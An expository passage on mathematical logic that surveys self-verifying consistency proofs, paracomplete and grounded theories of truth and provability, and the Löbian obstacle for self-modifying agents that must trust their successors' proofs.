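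Neither Grobner's theorem nor Artemov's similar result assumes that the theory is consistent. PA + (0 = 1) therefore has a proper selector proof of its own consistency, and so does PA⁻, which is PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). PA⁻ proves its own inconsistency, and it also proves that, for every x, it can prove that x is not a contradiction. These are compatible because PA⁻ also proves that it proves every sentence.

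The informal half of Artemov's method rules out PA + (0 = 1), since nobody accepts an argument that assumes 0 = 1. But this means the proof convinces only someone who already accepts the axioms. Artemov acknowledges that the proof's value depends on how much we trust the theory, and sees its benefit as not having to trust anything further. A proof of Con(PA), by contrast, needs a principle from outside PA, and the consistency of that principle is then a new question.

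### The claim about self-verifying machines

In the survey, Artemov concludes that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He also uses it against John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human minds surpass machines because no consistent machine can establish its own consistency. Artemov holds that a machine can do so in the sense that matters, and that the remaining work in making AI safe is engineering, alignment and formal verification. *Two Models of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) adds that people can trust infinitely many derivations by checking one finite certificate, either by hand or with an independent proof checker.

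The certificate exists, and a computer can check it. But a prover with contradictory axioms could produce a certificate of the same form, with every step correct by its own rules. Checking the certificate confirms only that the steps follow from the axioms, so a machine's use of this method to verify itself provides no evidence about whether its axioms are trustworthy.

### What PA can show about a successor

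Now let U be a stronger theory that might replace PA. A selector proof in PA of U's consistency produces, for each n, a PA proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in U. PA has such a proof exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → Con(U).

Gadsby traces this equivalence to Aleksandar Ignjatović. It allows any selector that PA can prove always gives a value, not only primitive recursive ones. We can prove both directions in PA.

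- Suppose every sentence "x does not code a contradiction in U" is provable in PA, and PA is consistent. If some x did code a contradiction in U, PA could check this and prove it. PA would then be inconsistent, so no such x exists.
- Suppose Con(PA) implies Con(U), and take any x. If x does not code a contradiction in U, PA can prove this by checking. If it does, U is inconsistent, so PA is inconsistent too and proves every sentence, including the one we want.

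A selector proof of consistency is thus a relative consistency proof in another form, with the same limits. PA does not prove Con(PA) → Con(PA⁺), where PA⁺ = PA + Con(PA), so it has no selector proof of consistency for PA⁺ or any theory that contains it. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed this limit independently in 2019, soon after Artemov's proof appeared.

PA⁻ passes the test, since PA proves that PA⁻ is consistent if PA is. Requiring a proper selector does not exclude PA⁻. Gadsby points out that relative consistency proofs usually come with a procedure for turning a contradiction in U into one in PA, and we can combine this procedure with Artemov's selector for PA. The proof for PA⁻ contains such a procedure.

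Selectors with more than one layer don't help either. With two layers, one function produces proofs that a second function produces proofs of F(x). Gadsby shows that any series provable this way already has an ordinary selector proof.

### Slow consistency

Some sound successors with new Π1 theorems do pass. The best-known example adds slow consistency, which is defined using the fast-growing function F_ε₀ from the following hierarchy. Let F₀(x) = x + 1. Each later function applies the previous one x + 1 times, starting from x, so F₁(x) = 2x + 1, F₂ grows exponentially, and F₃ grows like a tower of exponents. The hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals. At a limit such as ω, the input determines which earlier function is applied. F_ε₀(x) is the value at x of the function whose index is a tower of x + 1 copies of ω.

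PA proves that each function below F_ε₀ in the fast-growing hierarchy always has a value. It also proves that F_ε₀ has a value at 0, at 1, and at every other particular number, but not that it has a value at every x. Slow consistency states that PA with induction restricted to Σ_x formulas is consistent for every x at which F_ε₀ has a value. Since F_ε₀ always has one, slow consistency is true exactly when PA is consistent. Freund and Fedor Pakhomov constructed a selector proof of the consistency of PA + slow consistency. Gadsby notes that the result extends to theories that add slow consistency α times over, for every ordinal α below ε₀. PA therefore has infinitely many sound and strictly stronger successors whose consistency it can establish in Artemov's sense.

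| Successor to PA | Sound if PA is? | New Π1 theorems? | Selector proof of its consistency in PA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA + slow consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA⁺ = PA + Con(PA) | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA⁻ = PA + ¬Con(PA) | No | No | Yes |

If PA proved the sentence Con(U), U would prove no Π1 sentence that PA doesn't. Slow consistency therefore shows that selector proofs allow more than proofs of Con(U) do, but not much more. If PA proves Con(PA) → Con(U), then PA⁺ proves Con(U), and therefore every Π1 theorem of U. So a successor that passes the test proves no Π1 sentence that PA⁺ doesn't.

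### The assurance that remains

Suppose PA has a selector proof of U's consistency with a primitive recursive selector. Then if PA is consistent, so is U. If U were inconsistent, some number n would code a proof of a contradiction in U. PA would prove this by checking n, but the selector would also give a PA proof that n does not code such a proof, so PA would be inconsistent. Because U contains Q, its consistency implies that its Π1 theorems are true. This argument assumes only that PA is consistent, whereas relying on a PA proof of Con(PA) → Con(U) also requires assuming that PA does not prove certain false sentences.

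We draw this conclusion from outside PA, assuming that PA is consistent. PA itself can prove only a weaker result. If U proves that every number has a checkable property P, PA can prove that P holds for each particular number, and can prove that it can do this for every number, but it may be unable to prove that every number has P. For Σ1 sentences, even the outside guarantee fails. For example, PA⁻ proves that some number codes a contradiction in PA, which is false if PA is consistent.

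The serial approach can also be applied to truth directly. The full certificate for U consists of the sentences Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ. Its serial version has a sentence for each number d and each φ in PA's language:

if d codes a proof of φ in U, then φ.

When U is PA, these sentences are the instances of explicit reflection, and PA has a selector proof of them. In this sense PA can certify an exact copy of itself, which Löb's theorem rules out for the ordinary certificate.

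PA cannot do the same for a U that proves new theorems in PA's language. If it could, then, as with the ordinary certificate, PA could check any proof of φ in U and conclude φ, so φ would already be a theorem of PA. PA has a selector proof of the serial certificate exactly when PA proves that U adds no new theorems in PA's language. Milawa requires this kind of guarantee before it switches to a new proof checker.

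## Does giving up classical logic remove the limit?

Tarski's theorem prevents a classical theory with enough arithmetic from having a truth predicate for its whole language. Truth theories over PA, such as CT⁻, avoid the problem by applying "true" only to sentences that don't contain the word. In a weaker logic, a language can have a truth predicate that covers all its sentences. One sentence in such a language could then state that all of a theory's theorems are true, and one might hope to prove it in the theory itself by showing that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

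### A language with its own truth predicate

Tarski's proof uses a liar sentence L, which is equivalent to "L is not true". Classical logic includes excluded middle, the principle that φ or ¬φ holds for every sentence φ, so L must be either true or not true.

In 1975 Saul Kripke constructed a language in which some sentences have no truth value. He defined "true" in stages, and at the first stage it applies to nothing. The sentence 0 = 0 is true by arithmetic, so at the next stage "'0 = 0' is true" becomes true, and so on. When further stages add nothing new, φ and "φ is true" have the same status for every φ. L never gets a value, because it would need to have one already.

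A logic is paracomplete if it allows sentences that one can neither assert nor deny. To avoid contradiction, such a logic has to give up more than excluded middle. Intuitionistic logic, the best-known logic without that principle, still derives a contradiction if a sentence L is equivalent to its own negation. If we assume L, we get ¬L, which contradicts the assumption, so ¬L follows. But ¬L implies L, so we have both. Kripke's language blocks this argument because it allows proof by contradiction only for sentences that have a truth value.

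### Curry's paradox

Restricting negation doesn't help with Curry's paradox, because the paradox doesn't use negation. Löb described essentially the same paradox at the end of his paper. Let A be any sentence, and let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then A".

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ↔ (True(⌜C⌝) → A) | The diagonal lemma supplies C |
| 2 | True(⌜C⌝) ↔ C | The principle for truth, applied to C |
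| 3 | True(⌜C⌝) → (True(⌜C⌝) → A) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | True(⌜C⌝) → A | Contraction |
| 5 | C | Line 4 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 6 | True(⌜C⌝) | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | A | Modus ponens, from lines 4 and 6 |

Contraction is the rule for inferring φ → ψ from φ → (φ → ψ). It turns a conclusion that needs the assumption φ twice into one that needs it once. Since A is arbitrary, a theory in which all seven lines hold proves every sentence.

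In Kripke's language, "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". Contraction holds for this conditional, but φ → φ does not hold in general, because it amounts to excluded middle. Line 2 fails for the same reason, so the language has the right truth predicate, but the principle that governs it cannot be stated there. In *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), the philosopher Hartry Field added a new conditional that makes line 2 hold for every sentence. This conditional does not obey contraction, so the proof stops at line 3.

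### Why a theory cannot say that its rules preserve truth

Field's logic accepts modus ponens. The natural way to say that modus ponens preserves truth is

if φ and φ → ψ are both true, then ψ is true.

In Field's theory, a sentence is interchangeable with the claim that it is true, so this amounts to (φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ψ. Suppose we add it to the theory as an axiom scheme and apply it to the Curry sentence.

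1. C → (C → A), by the choice of C.
2. C → C, which holds for Field's conditional.
3. C → (C ∧ (C → A)), by combining steps 1 and 2.
4. (C ∧ (C → A)) → A, by the new axiom.
5. C → A, from steps 3 and 4.

Step 5 yields C and then A, as in the original paradox. The theory had dropped contraction, but the new axiom restores it for C. The theory can use modus ponens without harm, but it becomes trivial if it also asserts that modus ponens preserves truth.

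Field concludes that a theory should not assert that its own rules preserve truth, but this does not make the rules suspect. In his view, accepting a rule means letting it constrain how strongly one believes its conclusion given its premises, which does not require believing that the rule always preserves truth.

Field's conclusion also shows where the usual proof of a theory's consistency fails. That proof argues by induction that all the theorems are true, because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Field's theory reasons classically about ordinary arithmetic, so if its axioms are computable, Gödel's second theorem applies to it and the proof must fail somewhere. It fails at the claim that the rules preserve truth. The claim is safe for sentences that obey excluded middle, including all those of PA's language, but this restricted version isn't enough, because a proof of an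 arithmetical theorem may use sentences about truth that do not obey excluded middle.

Jc Beall, who holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, agrees with Field that we cannot affirm that all valid arguments preserve truth. Julien Murzi and Lionel Shapiro disagree. In *Validity and Truth-Preservation* (2015), they point out that the usual arguments rely on another form of contraction. Step 3 uses the single assumption C twice, once directly and once to obtain C → A. Suppose a logic counts how often a proof uses each assumption, and a proof of "φ and ψ" cannot use one assumption for both parts. Then one C does not yield C ∧ (C → A), and the theory can assert that modus ponens preserves truth. But if its arithmetic is classical and its axioms are computable, Gödel's theorem still applies, so the proof of consistency has to fail at some other step.

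### Whittle's extension of any accepted theory

The philosopher Bruno Whittle applies Kripke's idea to provability instead of truth. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, asks whether we can extend any theory T that we accept to a theory U that proves a wide range of facts about what U itself can and cannot prove. Whittle's main construction keeps classical logic. It adds a new symbol Pr, meant to stand for "provable in U", along with two rules and an axiom:

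- From φ, infer Pr(φ).
- From ¬φ, infer ¬Pr(φ).
- If Pr holds of every sentence in a finite set, it holds of everything that follows logically from the set.

U proves its own consistency as follows. It proves 0 ≠ 1, so by the second rule it proves ¬Pr(0 = 1). Since 0 = 1 follows from any sentence together with its negation, the axiom implies that Pr never holds of both a sentence and its negation. U proves this as a single general statement. Whittle proves that all of U's theorems are true if T's axioms are true of the objects they are meant to describe.

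Gödel's argument does not apply to U because Pr violates the third provability condition, which requires U to prove every sentence of the form Pr(φ) → Pr(Pr(φ)). All of these sentences are true, but U does not prove some of them. Whittle considers the third condition desirable but not essential, and notes that many respected theories of truth, including Kripke's, lack the corresponding principle. Another of Whittle's theories meets all three conditions and still proves its own consistency. Its language can contain any amount of arithmetic but cannot form sentences about their own unprovability. Pr has to apply directly to sentences rather than to their code numbers, which would bring self-reference back.

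One objection is that Whittle's rules and axiom also hold if Pr means "true" in one of Kripke's senses, so it is unclear what makes Pr a provability predicate. Whittle answers that the intention behind the symbol settles its meaning, and that standard mathematical theories do not rule out unintended interpretations either. That is reasonable as an account of meaning, but it limits what the consistency proof shows. If T contains PA and has computable axioms, U also has the ordinary formula Prov_U. By Gödel's theorem, U does not prove ¬Prov_U(⌜0 = 1⌝). U therefore does not prove that every sentence with a proof in the ordinary sense satisfies Pr, or that a computer searching for a contradiction in U will never find one. Only Whittle's proof from outside U connects Pr with actual proofs.

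U also proves ¬Pr(φ) only when it refutes φ. It therefore never proves that a sentence it leaves undecided is unprovable.

The construction can still produce new theorems in T's own language. Suppose T has finitely many axioms, as ACA₀ does, and let τ be their conjunction.

1. U proves τ, and hence Pr(τ).
2. U proves ¬Pr(0 = 1).
3. By the axiom for Pr, 0 = 1 does not follow logically from τ. This is Con(T), which T does not prove if it is consistent.
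4. U now proves τ ∧ Con(T), so the same steps show that T + Con(T) is consistent, and so on through all the finite stages.

PA has infinitely many axioms, so applying these steps to them shows only that each finite part of PA is consistent, which PA already proves. Whittle's method does upgrade ACA₀, but justifying it requires assuming that ACA₀ is true, which ACA₀ cannot prove.

### Proving that a self-referential sentence is unprovable

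Let c name the sentence ¬Pr(c), which then means that it is itself unprovable. U proves neither this sentence nor its negation, and it does not prove that the sentence is unprovable. Whittle has another theory that does prove the sentence is unprovable, but that theory departs from classical logic.

The theory marks ¬Pr(c) as an exception because the sentence's truth depends on its own provability. From this mark, the theory derives that the sentence ¬Pr(c) is unprovable. A special restriction blocks the next classical step, which would replace the sentence's quotation with its name, c, and so prove ¬Pr(c) itself.

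So the theory no longer allows substituting equals for equals in such cases. It also drops the axiom that logical consequences of provable sentences are provable, which is now false, and replaces it with the weaker axiom that the theory never proves all the members of a set from which everything follows. Whittle stresses that classical logic still preserves truth here. The theory leaves some true conclusions unproved so that it can state that it doesn't prove them.

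### Weaver's logic of assertibility

Nik Weaver, a mathematician, keeps the step from a theorem to its reliability but drops the step back. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA and adds a symbol for assertibility, written here as Ast. The symbol applies to all sentences of the new language, including those that contain Ast. Arithmetic remains classical, but the logic of sentences with Ast is intuitionistic. The most important principles are:

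- **Capture:** φ → Ast(φ).
- **Modus ponens:** if φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ.
- **Generalisation:** "for all x, φ(x)" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every number n.

The system does not include release, Ast(φ) → φ. Weaver considers release circular, even though it looks obvious, because accepting it means trusting all proofs, including those that use release.

Release would also produce a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but capture implies that it is. So the system proves ¬L. With release, L would be assertible only if it were true, so the system could use ¬L to prove that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the system would prove both L and ¬L.

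One further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture makes this axiom assertible too. The system can then prove by induction on the length of proofs that

every theorem of this system is assertible.

Weaver's system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the same reasoning as in Artemov's contrived selector for PA, it proves that, for every number n, it can prove "n does not code a contradiction in this system". PA cannot get from these separate statements to the general one, but Weaver's system can do so within the scope of "assertible", using the principle of generalisation. It cannot then infer Con itself, because it has no release.

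Weaver shows, reasoning outside the new system, that if S is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence φ the new system doesn't prove φ, Ast(φ), Ast(Ast(φ)), or any sentence formed by applying Ast more times.

Within the system, however, its endorsement of itself rules out very little. The system proves ¬L, so it proves that L is not unassertible. If L were assertible, then 0 = 1 would be too, because ¬L is also assertible. The system therefore refutes the statement "0 = 1 is not assertible". Excluded middle would then let it infer that 0 = 1 is assertible, but intuitionistic logic does not. "Every theorem is assertible" is therefore a much weaker assurance than "every theorem is true".

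In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) draws the same consequence for a later system and takes it to mean that we cannot rule out a justification for 0 = 1. The later system adds a truth predicate that applies to its own sentences. If φ is meaningful, the equivalence between φ and "φ is true" is assertible. The system avoids the liar paradox by leaving open whether the liar sentence is meaningful. Weaver proves the system consistent, but its language is very small, with no quantifiers or arithmetic.

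Some of Weaver's systems include release as a rule, which infers φ only after a proof of Ast(φ). Adding this rule to the 2013 system strengthens it, because one use of the rule derives Con from "Con is assertible", and the system could not prove Con before. Weaver suggests accepting proofs with one use of release, then proofs with two, and so on. The system's own theorem about assertibility does not cover these proofs in the same form. If a proof of φ uses release k times, the system shows only the statement that places φ inside k + 1 nested occurrences of "assertible".

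### Ford's grounded arithmetic

Field, Whittle and Weaver all keep classical logic for ordinary arithmetic, but the computer scientist Bryan Ford changes that logic. His *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (2024) describes a choice among consistency, excluded middle for every sentence, and the freedom to define a symbol in terms of itself. Classical logic restricts such definitions because defining L as ¬L would otherwise produce a contradiction. Programmers routinely use recursive definitions, and some of their programs never finish.

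Ford allows all recursive definitions and treats a sentence as a computation that may or may not return a truth value. Defining L as ¬L is therefore allowed, but evaluating L never finishes because it requires evaluating L again. One has to prove that p is either true or false before using proof by contradiction on p, or before proving "if p then q" by assuming p and deriving q.

This requirement blocks Curry's paradox, which defines C as C → A. If we assume C, we can derive C → A from the definition and then A by modus ponens. But before concluding C → A, we have to prove that C has a truth value, which we can't do because evaluating C leads back to C.

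*Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) develops the idea into a theory called grounded arithmetic. Ford and coauthors have checked many of its properties in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that uses classical higher-order logic. For example, *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL* (Srikanth and Ford, 2026) proves that the liar and two other self-referential statements are computations that never terminate.

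| System | Distinctive feature | Checked in Isabelle/HOL | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic grounded arithmetic (BGA) | Any recursive definition, but no quantifiers | BGA is consistent and complete for its own semantics; it can prove that any given halting program halts | Proof by contradiction, and proof of an implication, for sentences without a proven truth value |
| Reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA) | "For all", decided by RGA's own proof search | RGA is consistent, and proves exactly the sentences that are true in its semantics | Excluded middle for quantified sentences |
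| Omega grounded arithmetic (OGA) | A rule that gives more quantified sentences a value | OGA is complete for its own semantics, and some sentences with a value are undecidable | A computable list of all the truths in its semantics |

These proofs show what is true of grounded arithmetic if Isabelle/HOL is sound. Isabelle/HOL's logic is classical and stronger than PA, so relying on the proofs still requires trusting a classical system.

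### What "true" means in reflective grounded arithmetic

RGA proves that addition and multiplication always have a result, unlike Willard's self-verifying theories. It can also represent every set of numbers that a computer can list. Yet Ford (2026) shows in *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* that it is both consistent and complete. Gödel's first theorem rules this out for a classical theory with these abilities and computable axioms.

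The explanation is that truth in RGA coincides with provability, partly by definition. "Every number has property P" is true in RGA if the system's own search finds a proof of P(x) for an arbitrary x. The statement is false if the search refutes P for some particular number. Otherwise it has no truth value, and Ford calls it ungrounded.

A computer can therefore list all of RGA's truths, which is impossible for the truths of ordinary arithmetic. Ford derives from this that, for some property P, RGA proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but "every number has property P" is ungrounded. A classical mathematician would call the general statement true. RGA doesn't prove it, but still counts as complete because the statement isn't one of RGA's truths.

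The change of logic has other drawbacks. A proof of an implication normally starts by assuming its first part, but in RGA this method fails if the assumption is ungrounded. RGA still allows the inference from ¬¬φ to φ, which intuitionistic logic rejects, and whenever it refutes a general statement it provides a counterexample. But RGA doesn't allow one to assume that a quantified sentence is true or false, so moving from PA to RGA replaces one notion of arithmetical truth with another rather than simply adding theorems.

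Ford (2026), in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, constructs a truth predicate for RGA's whole language as a program written in RGA. Tarski's theorem does not apply, because it requires a liar sentence to have a truth value. Ford proves several facts about the predicate in Isabelle/HOL:

- Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also derives that the formula is true.
- Every formula that is true in RGA's semantics is provable according to a proof checker written in RGA.
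- Truth according to the predicate implies provability according to that proof checker.

These results imply that RGA is consistent. The first result is less surprising than it may seem, because PA similarly proves Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝) for each of its theorems φ, and in RGA truth and provability apply to the same sentences. Deriving the truth of each theorem separately is also weaker than deriving the single sentence "every theorem is true".

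### Adopting a stronger system

RGA cannot certify that its own unlimited searches have definite yes-or-no answers. *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) adds one rule that supplies these certificates. If every instance φ(n) is certified to have a truth value, OGA certifies that "for all x, φ(x)" has one too. OGA can then certify, for instance, that any computable function either gives a result for every input or does not, even if nobody can tell which.

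With these certificates, Gödel's incompleteness takes a more familiar form, in which OGA's Gödel sentence has a truth value but OGA neither proves nor refutes it. Ford calls such sentences fictions, and proves that adding any finite number of true ones to OGA as axioms produces no contradiction. A computer can record what accepting a given fiction commits one to. However, a computer cannot list all of OGA's truths, as it can RGA's, so no mechanical search finds every true fiction and only true ones.

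In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (November 2026), Ford has RGA adopt a stronger version of itself. According to *Provability of Consistency*, a new inference rule called adoption-RGA turns RGA into a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺, to derive its consistency as a single general sentence. Artemov compares the rule to Joseph Shoenfield's restricted ω-rule for PA, which lets PA derive Con(PA). Shoenfield's rule infers "for all x, F(x)" when some computable function produces a proof of F(n) for every n, even if PA cannot verify that the function always succeeds.

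Changing the logic does not let RGA certify the new theorems of RGA⁺ before adopting it. The argument that a certified successor proves nothing new only requires RGA to check a particular proof, by a computation that halts, and to apply modus ponens. It does not use excluded middle, proof by contradiction or a self-referential sentence, so a paracomplete logic does not block it. Adopting RGA⁺, like moving from PA to PA + Con(PA), has to rest on something other than a proof in the old system that the new theorems are true.

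## Can an agent that rewrites itself rely on its successor's proofs?

Suppose a program can replace its own code with a successor that chooses its actions by proving theorems. The program then has to judge proofs that nobody has found yet. Designers of self-modifying agents have tried to do this within the agent's own theory, and their main obstacle has been Löb's theorem.

### The Gödel machine

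*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. At the start, one part interacts with the environment, for example using an ordinary learning algorithm, while another searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

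The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

Switching to the new program now has higher utility than continuing to run the present one.

The machine switches to a new program once it finds a proof that switching is better than continuing to run the present one. Continuing would include searching for other rewrites, so the proof must compare the new program with everything the machine might otherwise find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

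Consistency is enough when the comparison is a finite calculation, but not when the machine's lifetime is unlimited. The theory PA⁻ is consistent, but its false axiom ¬Con(PA) lets it prove that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds. A machine with this axiom could prove that it would benefit from running the search first and collecting a large reward afterwards, and it would then search forever.

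Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because it lacks the axioms or the time. He doesn't think this should worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But logicians do move from PA to PA + Con(PA) without a proof in PA that the new axiom is true.

Even Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher, which looks easy to justify, requires the machine to prove something about proofs it hasn't found yet. The speedup may be worth the short time the change takes, but a faster search is valuable only if it leads to good rewrites.

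Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving AI systems, including several named after the Gödel machine, mostly rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores rather than proofs.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated the difficulty in a simpler model. An agent has a goal G and reasons in a theory T. It performs an action b only after proving b̄ → G in T, where b̄ is the sentence "action b is performed".

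Now the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that doing so leads to G. It can try to reason as follows, where □ means "T proves".

1. The successor's code shows that it performs b only if it has proved b̄ → G. So if it performs b, then □(b̄ → G).
2. If □(b̄ → G), then b̄ → G.
3. So if the successor performs b, the goal is met.

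Step 2 requires T's own soundness, at least for sentences of this form. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a given b only if it already proves b̄ → G. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs step 2 for every available action. It would therefore have to prove that all of these actions, including the disastrous ones, lead to the goal.

Suppose the successor is to run a nuclear reactor without causing a meltdown, and T proves that withdrawing all the control rods causes one. If the successor found a proof in T that withdrawing them was safe, and acted on it, T would be inconsistent. A consistent T can't prove that this will never happen, so the agent can't approve the successor, even though the two have the same axioms and the same rule.

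The agent could avoid step 2 by predicting exactly what the successor will do, since it can check any particular proof in T. But then it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require a solution to work even when the agent cannot predict the successor's actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle. An agent that never builds a successor has the same problem, because it relies on its own later proofs whenever it decides to keep running.

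### Successors with weaker theories

Step 2 is valid if the successor reasons in a theory U for which T proves reflection. U then has to lack some of T's theorems, because a consistent T can't prove the consistency of a theory that includes it. For example, an agent that uses R₁₀₀, which is PA with uniform reflection added a hundred times, can approve a successor that uses R₉₉, which can approve one that uses R₉₈, and so on. After a hundred replacements, the agent uses PA and can't approve another successor of this kind. The designer has to fix the number of replacements in advance.

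One remedy is an endless sequence of theories, T₀, T₋₁, T₋₂ and so on, in which each theory proves reflection for the next. Albert Visser's sequence does this, with an exception that applies only if the set theory ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, an agent using this sequence can therefore replace itself forever.

The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, let Z be Con(ZF), and let S be the base arithmetic plus Z plus the statement "some theory in the sequence is consistent with Z".

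1. Reason in S, and let T₋ₙ be such a theory. Since ZF is consistent, the exception doesn't apply, so T₋ₙ proves reflection for the next theory. If the next theory refuted Z, Z would be false. T₋ₙ + Z therefore proves that the next theory is consistent with Z.
2. So T₋ₙ + Z proves all of S's axioms. Since T₋ₙ + Z is consistent, so is S.
3. S has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The base arithmetic plus Z therefore proves that no theory in the sequence is consistent with Z.
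4. But T₀ + Z proves that T₋₁ is consistent with Z, as in step 1. T₀ + Z is therefore inconsistent, which means that T₀ refutes Z. The same argument works for every later theory.

Whether this matters depends on the goal. An agent whose goal is to print a contradiction in ZF can prove that a search will succeed, start the search, and never reach the goal. If the goal is instead that some checkable event never happens, then b̄ → G is a Π1 sentence. If ZF is consistent, the theories are too, so their Π1 theorems are true and the agent's proofs about such a goal are reliable.

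### A parameter that counts down

Benja Fallenstein's remedy, called parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same theory. Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and call the new theory T_κ. Its new axioms, one for each formula φ, are

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axioms of T_κ thus state that whatever T_κ proves is true with κ lowered by one. They refer to the theory that contains them, as Kleene's axiom does, but they are harmless because κ is lowered. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true, so every theorem of T_κ holds for κ = 0 (assuming PA is sound). If κ is 1, the axioms state only that these theorems hold for κ = 0, which we have just shown, so every theorem holds for κ = 1 too. Repeating this argument shows that every theorem holds when κ is any ordinary number.

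An agent can use T_κ when its goal divides into time steps. It acts only after proving that nothing will go wrong during the next κ steps. Suppose it wants to spend one step building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only after proving in T_κ that its next κ steps are safe. By the new axiom, the agent can infer from such a proof that κ − 1 of the successor's steps are safe. If it also proves that the building step is safe, it has the κ safe steps its rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

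A goal that doesn't mention κ, such as "the factory eventually gets built", is harder. If the successor proves that its action achieves the goal, the agent can infer only that, if κ > 0, the action achieves it. T_κ does not prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. Adding κ > 0 as an axiom gives a consistent theory, but the axioms still refer to proofs in the old T_κ, so an agent using the new theory can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that the new theory proves it.

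T_κ also proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't. If we replace κ by 0 throughout a proof, every new axiom becomes trivially true, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ is already a theorem of PA. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent keep its logic through any number of replacements, but doesn't give it a stronger one.

### Replaceable software in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in the proof assistant HOL4. They were working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also supported Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work. They distinguish "outer" HOL, in which they write proofs, from "inner" HOL, a formal description of the same logic.

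Their automation, about 1,800 lines of code, builds a model of inner HOL and proves that a given sentence φ has the same meaning in that model as in outer HOL. An earlier soundness theorem states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Together, these results give "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". To build the model, they assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking power sets of smaller sets or unions of fewer than that many smaller sets.

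This reflection can't simply be repeated, because the proofs in inner HOL can't use the assumption about the inaccessible cardinal. If they can assume n nested inaccessibles, the outer proof has to assume n + 1, so a successor would again have to be weaker than its predecessor.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that checks replacements. Let L(t) state that there are t nested inaccessibles. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The first version, v₀, installs an update v only if it comes with a proof in inner HOL that

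for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).

We can verify v₀ as follows.

1. Prove Safe(0, v₀) directly, by checking how v₀ behaves before any update.
2. If v₀ accepts an update v, the required proof exists. By reflection, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.
3. This holds for every update that v₀ accepts, so L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Steps 1 and 3 show that L(t) implies Safe(t, v₀) for every t, so v₀ meets the same standard that its updates must meet. Reflection reduces the number of inaccessibles by one, but the update also reduces the number of remaining updates by one, from t + 1 to t, so the two reductions offset each other. Fallenstein and Kumar call the method model polymorphism because the proof may build a different model for each t.

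To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, we still have to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theory with a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, provides a model of HOL in which this assumption is true. HOL can't prove the assumption, so the designer still has to trust something outside HOL to accept it, but only has to do so once.

The method verifies one stated property and doesn't certify the new version's logic. An update could accept later updates based on proofs in a stronger logic, but only after a proof in HOL, under the same assumptions, shows that doing so is safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important practical difficulty came from HOL's type variables, and that the theoretical work had given no reason to expect it.

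### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might do better if it didn't demand proofs. Löb's theorem depends on the step from "provable" to "true", and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied probability assignments for a language that can refer to its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Let P(φ) be the probability of the sentence φ. They showed that some assignment obeys the usual laws of probability, gives the axioms probability 1, and satisfies the following principle for all rational numbers a and b:

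if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The assignment is therefore certain of its own values to within any margin of error, though not exactly. The existence proof maps each assignment P to the set of assignments that are certain of P's values in this sense. By a fixed-point theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set.

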